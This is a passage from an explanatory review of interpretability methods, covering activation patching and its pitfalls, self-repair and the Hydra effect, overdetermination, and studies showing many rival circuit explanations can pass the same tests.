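Taking replacement values from real inputs, as resampling does, avoids some strange states, such as those caused by adding random noise. But real values can still combine into a strange state, as the two real points did in the disc example. Copying a larger piece leaves fewer opportunities for a mismatch. If a researcher copies the whole residual stream at one token, that token's state is real, though it may not fit the states of the other tokens. The researcher also learns less about which information in the copied state mattered.

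Another remedy is to measure how unusual the patched activation is. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that does this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The library uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average and gives more weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary little. If a patched activation is far from the average, the library labels it harmless when the patch has a small effect and pernicious when the effect is large.

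These labels are useful as warnings, but they don't settle whether a test is valid. A large effect is usually what the researcher was looking for, and a dormant behavioral change produces a small one. Distance from the average can also miss a strange state near the middle of the data. In the A-or-B network above, the average of the two kinds of A activation has a distance of zero by definition, but no input produces it, and the network gives it a score of 0, which doesn't count as an A.

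The same fact weakens another remedy, moving a patched activation to the nearest point between ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues report that this removes the change from B to A in their example, and take it as confirmation that the unused pathway was responsible. But the nearest point is that same average, so the change also disappears for the second kind of B, where the patch had worked through unit 1, which the network does use. Grant and colleagues also propose a more direct check, which is to isolate the part of the patched activation that differs from its nearest real neighbors, add it to many other ordinary activations, and see whether the outputs change. This tests whether that part is in the behavioral null-space, but only for the activations the researcher tries.

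Researchers can also discourage states the network doesn't reach on its own by adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to distributed alignment search. Suppose a swap should leave the network representing "first name Mary, second name John". The researcher averages the network's real activations on inputs that give the proposed algorithm those two values. The penalty grows as the swapped activation gets farther from that average.

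Grant and colleagues added this loss to an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small penalty, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and interchange accuracy stayed about the same. They then trained a small classifier on artificial data with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise. A version of the loss that applies only to the meaningful dimensions, with no reward for behavior, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% either way, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

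The directions found with the new loss also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Across 30 searches, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes. But the searches used different losses, so something else about the losses could explain part of the relationship. The method also needs real examples with the right combination of values, and the language-model dataset had so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate them. They acknowledge that an unused pathway could still be active even when the distance is smaller.

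Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and also checking a direction's role in other ways. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a given token passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch, whereas signals can bypass a patch in an MLP. Their residual-stream direction also closely matched the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions would typically score about 0.03). Patching at a bottleneck can still produce unusual states, however. The altered activations that Grant and colleagues measured with all three methods were in the residual stream.

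It may also help to choose what to patch without looking at the effect of patching. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the residual stream into groups of directions, or subspaces, using only the network's activations. Their method searches for a division in which each activation has a close neighbor within every subspace, which tends to make the subspaces independent. Patching then provides a separate test, because the search did not optimize for its effects.

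Huang and Hahn ran five such tests based on known circuits in GPT-2 small. Each test measured how concentrated the effect of changing one piece of information was in a few subspaces, with 0 meaning an even spread. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.56 for the best alternative. In one test, patching the most important subspace had an effect of 3.60, while the next largest effect was 0.03.

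These scores don't show that the patched states were ordinary, but the method aims for subspaces that meet the condition from the disc example. If they varied independently, every combination of their values could occur naturally, and swapping one would be safe. In practice, the method merges two subspaces only if they share more than a set amount of information, so some dependence can remain.

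## Why can removing a part that matters show no effect?

A test that keeps a network in ordinary states can still reject a true hypothesis, because the network may have a second way of producing the same output. Suppose two attention heads each add 4 to the input of a later neuron, and the neuron's output can't rise above 5. The neuron outputs 5 with both heads working, 4 with either one removed, and 0 with both removed. A researcher who removes one head at a time will measure two effects of 1 and may conclude that neither head matters much, although together they produce the whole output. If the limit were 4, removing either head alone would not change the output. The output had room to fall, so this isn't a floor effect.

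Philosophers have long challenged the idea that an effect must depend on its cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and it shatters. If both rocks hit at once, either one alone would have broken the bottle, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, her throw alone broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. David Lewis accepted that a cause need not pass the simple test of asking whether the effect would have happened without it. An ablation experiment uses that test, so it can miss a cause like Suzy's throw.

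### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found preemption in the indirect-object circuit, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Four of them already behaved much like name movers before the removal. Path patching had identified the original three because it holds the other heads at their normal values, so the backups could not respond.

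The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it recompute. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

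In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its severed heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They did not report self-repair as an overall percentage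 of the direct effect, because dividing by small direct effects produced extreme values.

Some of the repair happens because the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10, and a head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but it also shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number. If this makes everything that remains 2% larger, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and warned that the figure is rough.

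### Does the network really repair itself?

Two quite different mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3:

| What a later part does | Normal run | First part removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cancels 70% of what the first part adds | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Adds 0.7 only if the first part is missing | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

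If the later part is a backup, the first part was producing the entire output, and a researcher who dismisses it has wrongly rejected the hypothesis that it matters. If the later part always cancels most of the first part's output, no repair takes place, and the ablation correctly measured the first part's net effect as 0.3. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check what the later part does when nothing has been removed.

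Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is cancellation that was going on all along. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they set it to a series of strengths, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it favors neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each strength, they measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, most followed a straight line:

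contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a direction has own = 1 and γ = −2. In the normal network it contributes −1, so it works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. The same rule gives both values, but a researcher who ablated the core would see the direction change from hurting to helping and might call it a backup.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers call the 52 of these with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two new ones, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The alignment between a direction's input weights and the core's output also helped predict the size of its slope. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the test could reach fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

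On this account, ordinary ablations set λ to an uncontrolled value that varies from prompt to prompt, which could explain much of the noise in earlier studies. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because replacing a signal with its opposite may not shrink the residual stream the way removing it does.

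Evidence from ordinary runs also suggests that cancellation is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, at least in the first two-thirds of the network. Strengthening a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, almost linearly. Removing that output sometimes made the next layer add to the missing direction instead.

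The cancellation account is probably right for many late MLPs. At layer 23 in McGrath's model, where compensation tracked the lost contribution most closely, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs canceling less. But a straight line rules out only a backup that switches on suddenly, not one that turns on gradually. For example, a direction with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the normal network and steadily more as the signal weakens, as a gradual backup would.

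The backup name movers are the least settled case. Patrawala's team did not find layers undoing each other in GPT-2, the family in which Wang's team discovered these heads. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that the backups can copy names but normally receive a signal that the copying is already done. The newer account also rests mainly on one true-or-false task, and the 81 directions were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth.

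### Genes that cover for a missing gene

Biologists have a similar problem when they remove a gene to find out what it does. They can knock it out permanently with a mutation, or knock it down temporarily with a reagent that blocks its products. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reviews cases in which a knockout does less harm than a knockdown, although one would expect it to do at least as much.

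Rossi and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a gene active in the blood vessels of zebrafish. Knocking the gene down with an injected reagent caused severe vessel defects, but most mutants without a working copy looked normal. To test whether the reagent was toxic, the researchers injected it into the mutants, which had no working *egfl7* for it to block. A toxic reagent should have harmed them too, but they had few or no defects. The mutants also made more of some related proteins, the Emilins, while the knockdown fish did not. The mutation had apparently triggered a compensating response that hid the gene's role.

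Compensation doesn't explain every such mismatch. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten genes whose knockout had a milder effect than their knockdown, and researchers had proposed a specific compensating gene for only two. Side effects of the knockdown reagent may explain some of the others. Compensation can also depend on age. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* cites work that found it in older mutant fish but not in younger ones.

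The permanent intervention misled researchers here, but the temporary one misled them when Otchy and colleagues silenced brain areas in songbirds. In a neural network, compensation happens within the same forward pass, so researchers can't avoid it by acting quickly. They can instead freeze the other parts, as path patching does.

### What patching one part at a time can't detect

A part can also seem to have no effect because researchers measure only the final output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling downhill, ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

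Similarly, researchers looking for features that affect the output of the small model Pythia-70M had found one that continues number sequences, but nothing that feeds into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then number sequences, then increasing sequences.

There is a more general limit on tests of single parts. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which hypotheses such tests can't tell apart. Suppose part A feeds part B, and their outputs are a and b. The network computes b as 2a, and on the normal run a = 1 and b = 2. If a researcher patches A, B recomputes and the state moves along the line b = 2a. If the researcher patches B, A stays the same and the state moves along the line a = 1. Patching one part at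 a time never leaves these two lines. Now take two hypotheses about the final output:

H₁ = a + b

H₂ = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

The extra term in H₂ is an interaction between the parts, and it is zero everywhere on both lines:

| Intervention | a | b | H₁ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its normal value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
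| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Patching one part at a time cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, even though they differ on what B does. Raising b from 2 to 5 always adds 3 to the output under H₁, but under H₂ it adds 3 when a is 1 and 9 when a is 3.

The number of hidden possibilities grows with the number of parts. If a hypothesis can be any polynomial in a and b of degree three or less, it has 10 coefficients. Data from the two lines can determine only 7 combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five parts, the hypothesis has 56 coefficients and the data can determine only 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

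These figures apply to idealized connections in which b changes linearly with a. The same mathematics shows that a connection through a normalization step can hide only terms of the fifth degree or higher. In trained networks, the states scatter around the lines, so no hypothesis in the tested class is completely hidden.

Patching one part at a time can still give very weak evidence of an interaction. Kadu's team examined 185 runs, each on a pair of attention layers in GPT-2 small or one of two newer Qwen models. They estimated the hidden interaction term for each pair and compared its size on the states reached by patching one layer at a time and by patching both together. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both. This shows how easily single-part patching could miss such an interaction, but it does not show that the networks contain one.

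### Testing whether an effect carries over

To find out whether B's effect depends on A, a researcher needs the output Y in four situations:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed, B held) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

T is zero if B has the same effect whatever A does. In the table, H₁ gives 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0, while H₂ gives 6 − (−3) − 6 + 3 = 6. The test also detects the interaction between the two heads from the start of this section. When the neuron's limit is 4, removing either head leaves 4 and removing both leaves 0, so T is 0 − 4 − 4 + 4 = −4.

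Kadu and colleagues ran this four-point test on the indirect-object circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They tried 256 combinations of replacement values in each of 31 runs. When they altered the S-inhibition head, the name mover's effect shifted by a median of 2.62% of its usual size. The largest shift in a run was typically 17.4%.

They then preregistered their criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence patterns. The changes were small enough to meet the criteria in all eight patterns. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of those heads' interactions were too small to separate from rounding error. The researchers therefore still call the result exploratory.

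Single-part patching would have given a usable estimate of the name mover's effect here, but the joint test was needed to know that. Predicting T from single-part data with a cubic formula gave a median error of 7.45 logits, while assuming that T was zero gave an error of 0.010.

The researchers fixed the name mover's output, so they did not test the main function of S-inhibition heads in the circuit, which is to change what the name mover copies. Because the four-point test fixes outputs, it would also miss a backup head, which compensates by changing its own output. To find a backup, researchers have to remove a part while leaving the others free to respond, then remove it again together with the suspected backup.

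### The cost of testing parts together

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 481 million sets of five. Each set may also need tests at several values. Testing every combination of four values per part would determine all the coefficients of a cubic formula, but it would require 16 tests for two parts, 1,024 for five and about a million for ten.

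Researchers therefore look for shortcuts, such as removing the parts they have already found and searching again. Wang's team discovered the backup heads this way. Mueller points out that this works for preemption but not for overdetermination, where removing any single part shows no effect, so researchers can't tell which part to remove first.

Overdetermination seems to occur in language models. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case, and noted that the effects of similar parts usually add up, so removing any one of them has a detectable effect. Chen and colleagues have since identified connections in GPT-2 small that behave like inputs to an OR gate. Removing one barely changed the output, but removing two changed it much more.

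Search methods that rely on slopes, such as attribution patching, are especially likely to miss these connections. If two heads each push a neuron to its limit, slightly weakening one makes no difference, so the slope is zero. Chen's team avoids this problem by adding one denoising search instead of testing every combination.

Even together, the two searches miss some arrangements. If a behavior needs any two of three parts, it continues when one is removed from a working network and doesn't return when one is restored to a corrupted network. Showing that these parts matter requires changing at least two of them at once.

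## Can a false hypothesis pass every test?

Redundancy can also help wrong explanations pass. If several parts of a network could each produce a behavior, researchers may find several contradictory explanations that each fit every result. A stricter test would have caught the false acceptances described so far, in which errors canceled out or a test of single parts missed an interaction. It is harder to know what to do when contradictory explanations all have perfect scores.

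Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests.

### 45,702 explanations of one network

Méloux's team chose a network so small that they could list a large share of the possible explanations. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation consisted of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, that combine to give XOR, along with the neurons that hold each gate's result.

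One search started from circuits:

1. The researchers ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, without the other neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.
2. In each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer, looking for thresholds that turn a neuron's activation into a 0 or a 1. The result had to be a logic gate applied to the labels of the neurons feeding into it. If several thresholds worked, they followed up each one, and if none worked, they dropped that interpretation. On average, 535.8 interpretations per circuit survived, or 45,543 in total.

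The other search started from algorithms. The researchers took two formulas for XOR, matched their intermediate gates with different groups of neurons, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula. Together, the two searches found 45,702 explanations of the same tiny network.

In another XOR network of the same size, the researchers listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit, which shows how so many can arise. One neuron's activation evidently falls as more of the inputs are 1, so there are two places to put a threshold:

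| Inputs | Activation | Label with threshold −0.003 | Label with threshold 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is 1 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower threshold and "neither" with the higher one. A second neuron can be divided in the same two ways. XOR requires one threshold of each kind, and either neuron can have either one, so there are two families of 12 interpretations.

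The totals therefore exaggerate how much the hypotheses differ. The neuron is better described as indicating how many inputs are 1, and both labels are crude versions of that description because the search allowed only yes-or-no labels. Also, two of the formulas that passed the interchange test in this network, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which state is labelled 1. Other rival hypotheses differ in substance, such as in which of two neurons holds the result of "at least one".

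Some of the rival interpretations would probably fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing. If the neuron in the table only computes "not both", its activations in the first two rows should be interchangeable, and if it only computes "neither", those in the last two rows should be. Causal scrubbing would swap these activations, whereas checking that labels are consistent involves no swaps.

### Larger networks and more tasks

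Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches in networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. Over that range, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These counts leave out networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. The true numbers are higher because the researchers had to skip circuits that kept most of the network.

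Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and showed no clear change after that. Having to compute more gates apparently limits how many explanations can fit the same network.

This is one reason to be careful about applying the results to language models, which do a huge number of things. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so apart from some random noise, a circuit has to get just four cases right, while a circuit for a language task could fail on many more.

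The researchers also tried a somewhat more realistic network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 working ones in its last few layers. Each of these forms a working circuit for the full network when combined with all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209. Méloux's team argue that if the problem disappears in large models, somebody needs to show why. That is reasonable, but nobody can repeat their count in a large model, so we don't know how many serious alternatives a typical published circuit has.

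### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers sometimes propose rival explanations of the same kind of network. One example is a network that receives two rearrangements of five objects, a and b, and has to output the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as doing both, one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and combining two of them is called group multiplication.

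Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. It then scores every candidate c by

score(c) = trace(M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock works the same way, with each hour as a rotation of 30 degrees. For a candidate answer c to a + b, the score is 2 cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 3 + 4, the candidate 7 scores 2, while 8 scores 1.73 and 1 scores −2.

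The account passed four kinds of test:

- **Output scores.** The traces of just two types of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores for the 120 answers.
- **Input weights.** Almost all the variation in the input weights came from the entries of these matrices.
- **Neurons.** For most neurons, 88% of the variation in activations came from M(a), M(b) and their product.
- **Ablations.** Removing the product of the main type of matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 for guessing at random. Removing what the account treats as noise did no harm and often helped.

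*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. In its account, the network doesn't multiply matrices. A typical neuron is near zero exactly when the combined rearrangement moves a certain object to a certain place, such as the second object to fourth place. Otherwise, it is active and favors the answers that don't do this. Every active neuron therefore favors the right answer, but only some favor any given wrong answer. A series of causal interventions seemed to support this account too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent and point out that, without agreed criteria, researchers have no good grounds for preferring one.

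Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the accounts by trying to turn them into proofs. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, but a good explanation should allow a faster proof. The researchers build an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation claims and calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. They then calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must be right too.

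Wu's team trained 100 networks. For every one, the coset account guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%, which is true of any network. The matrix account didn't yield a useful guarantee either, because it didn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices. Its ablations had shown only that the product was present and that the network needed it.

The researchers then worked out a third account, in which the main neurons use five evenly spaced points. Rearranging the five objects rearranges the points in the same way. If each point is a vector of length 1, its product with itself is 1 and its product with any other point is −1/4. On a given input, each neuron covers a pair of points, p and q, and adds this to a candidate's score:

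−w × (p · q′)

The strength w is never negative, and it is zero if p and q are the same point. Applying to q the difference between the candidate and the right answer gives q′. For the right answer there is no difference, so q′ is q and every pair adds w/4. For a wrong answer, some points land on others, and those pairs subtract w instead. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

Both earlier teams had noticed part of this. The weights are built from matrix entries, and they also stay the same under any rearrangement that leaves the relevant point in place, which is the coset pattern. The new account also explained why networks in the first study had learned one type of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, because a complete mechanism needs at least 25 neurons for the first type and 100 for the second.

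The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and the calculation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many didn't work as the account described, even though all 100 showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported.

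Wu's team also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that they knew did not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction as before. So the interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an account, they point out, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic. The two earlier accounts described something real but were incomplete, and their tests had not shown how much was missing.

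### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search matches a network to an algorithm by rotating the network's activations. A rotation is a linear map, so it can only mix the numbers in fixed proportions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search can use any reversible map, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with every network that does the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every possible answer can be reached from some activation in each layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

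The proof works because a sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Suppose a network computes XOR in some unknown way, and the proposed algorithm stores V₁ ("at least one input is 1") and V₂ ("not both are 1"). Each input produces a different activation, so the map can identify the input and look up the two values. On the input 11, V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0. If an experimenter sets V₁ to its value on 00, both variables are 0, and the algorithm outputs 0. The map only has to translate this pair into some activation for which the network also outputs 0. The network then passes the interchange test because the map computes V₁ and V₂, even if the network doesn't.

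The researchers showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". With a complex nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was 100% even in untrained models with random weights. The search also aligned the algorithm with trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, which started to learn the task around training step 3,000, one nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained.

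However, the code book may not cover new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. Testing on new names therefore rules out many of these false alignments. The main experiments used new test sentences that could contain familiar names, so it matters which part of the input is new.

Allowing only linear maps would also help, but there is evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, and a linear search could miss those. In Sutter's experiments, the accuracy of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. Sutter's team know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

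### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its example is a language model with random weights, which processed 300 sentences from movie reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it doesn't explain the probe's accuracy. Random networks carry information about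 their inputs, so a probe can find that information even though the network never learned to use it.

The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its success on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned the proposed mechanism. Sutter's nonlinear maps fail this check because they did as well in random models as in trained ones, while the linear maps do better on it.

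Researchers can also randomize only one block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the network. Each control rules out a different explanation. For example, if a result still holds when only the later layers are random, it doesn't depend on what those layers learned. Many controls require no training and very little computation.

But a random-network control can't help researchers choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network. All 85 circuits in the XOR network had the same perfect score, so they would all pass or all fail any comparison based on that score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of such ties. If the explanations are too flexible, as with complex probes, researchers can restrict which ones they allow. If the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, researchers need more varied interventions.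 Running fewer tests can't break a tie, because explanations that passed all the tests will also pass any subset of them.

### Passed tests that did not carry over

Even a correct result may not support the use someone wants to make of it. For example, patching may show that a layer matters when a model recalls a fact. Li and Subramani cite 2023 work by Hase and colleagues showing that researchers can't straightforwardly infer from such a result where to edit the model to change the fact.

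Patching and editing can point to different layers without contradiction, because patching tests what the model normally uses, while editing tests what would be enough to override it. Suppose layer 5 retrieves a fact and layer 8 passes it on. Restoring layer 5 in a corrupted run brings back the right answer, so patching points to layer 5. Editing layer 8 can still change the answer by making that layer replace whatever it receives.

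Results may also not hold for other prompts. The indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 well on average across sentences built from a few templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. They also describe a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, which found that circuits for individual indirect-object prompts fall into families. The single circuit identified for the task may therefore be an average of several.

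Li and Subramani measured this kind of consistency across five models and six tasks. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of parts by estimated importance as that prompt's circuit. They then calculated what share of each circuit was made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The median share was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

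Part of this consistency comes from heads and MLPs that almost every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Circuits of neurons are more specific but change from prompt to prompt, so neither level of detail gave circuits that were both specific and consistent. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

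The choice of search method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from two published papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

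Different circuits can also contain the same mechanism. Bayat Makou's team searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, and extracted 75 using common, rare and mid-frequency tokens. The circuits looked specialized, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with only one kind of token also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The team calls this "phantom specialization". Their search removes connections one at a time, so when two connections can replace each other, a small difference in the data can determine which one remains.

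### Which test removes which rival?

None of these tests removes every kind of wrong explanation:

| Added test | What it can remove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New names, topics or sentence patterns | Explanations fitted to the original prompts | Rivals may agree on the new prompts too |
| The same analysis on random networks | Results the method would produce for any network | Can't separate rivals that fit only the trained network |
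| Swaps that should change the answer | Right parts with the wrong labels | A flexible map can learn to pass |
| Removing another task's circuit | Parts that most tasks need | Doesn't test what the remaining parts compute |
| A proof of accuracy | Accounts that skip an important step | A good account may fail, and so far this works only for small networks |

Researchers also need to know how often the tests give wrong results, and can check this on models whose mechanism they already know. Wu's team did this by running the coset interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account. The transformers compiled from known programs, which showed the effect of different ablations, serve the same purpose.

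Bayat Makou's team used such models as a positive control, because they had found no evidence that Pythia copies rare and common tokens differently. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The circuit search then found different circuits for the two rules, and the circuits also differed in function.

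This makes the result for Pythia more convincing, although the test could still miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also can't detect specialization inside a single head or MLP. More generally, models with a known answer are usually small and have cleanly separated mechanisms, so failure on them counts heavily against a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a large language model.

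### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

One reply is that explanations can differ without conflicting. "The neuron counts the ones" and "the neuron helps to compute XOR" can both be true, at different levels of detail. The dispute over group multiplication also ended this way, with a third account that included the findings of the first two. But Méloux's team held the level of detail fixed and looked for explanations that contradict each other, so this reply applies to only part of their result.

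Another reply is that explanations only need to let people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, and note that the developers of distributed alignment search defended their method partly on these grounds. They also draw a comparison with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

This is a good answer if the rival hypotheses make the same predictions about everything anyone will want to know. For example, there is no need to choose between two matrices that describe the same rotation in different coordinates. But hypotheses that make the same predictions for every prompt tested so far may make different ones for a new prompt or for the effect of removing a part. Anyone who relies on the explanation then needs to know which is right. An experiment could settle the question, and it makes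 sense to look for the prompt or intervention where the predictions differ most.

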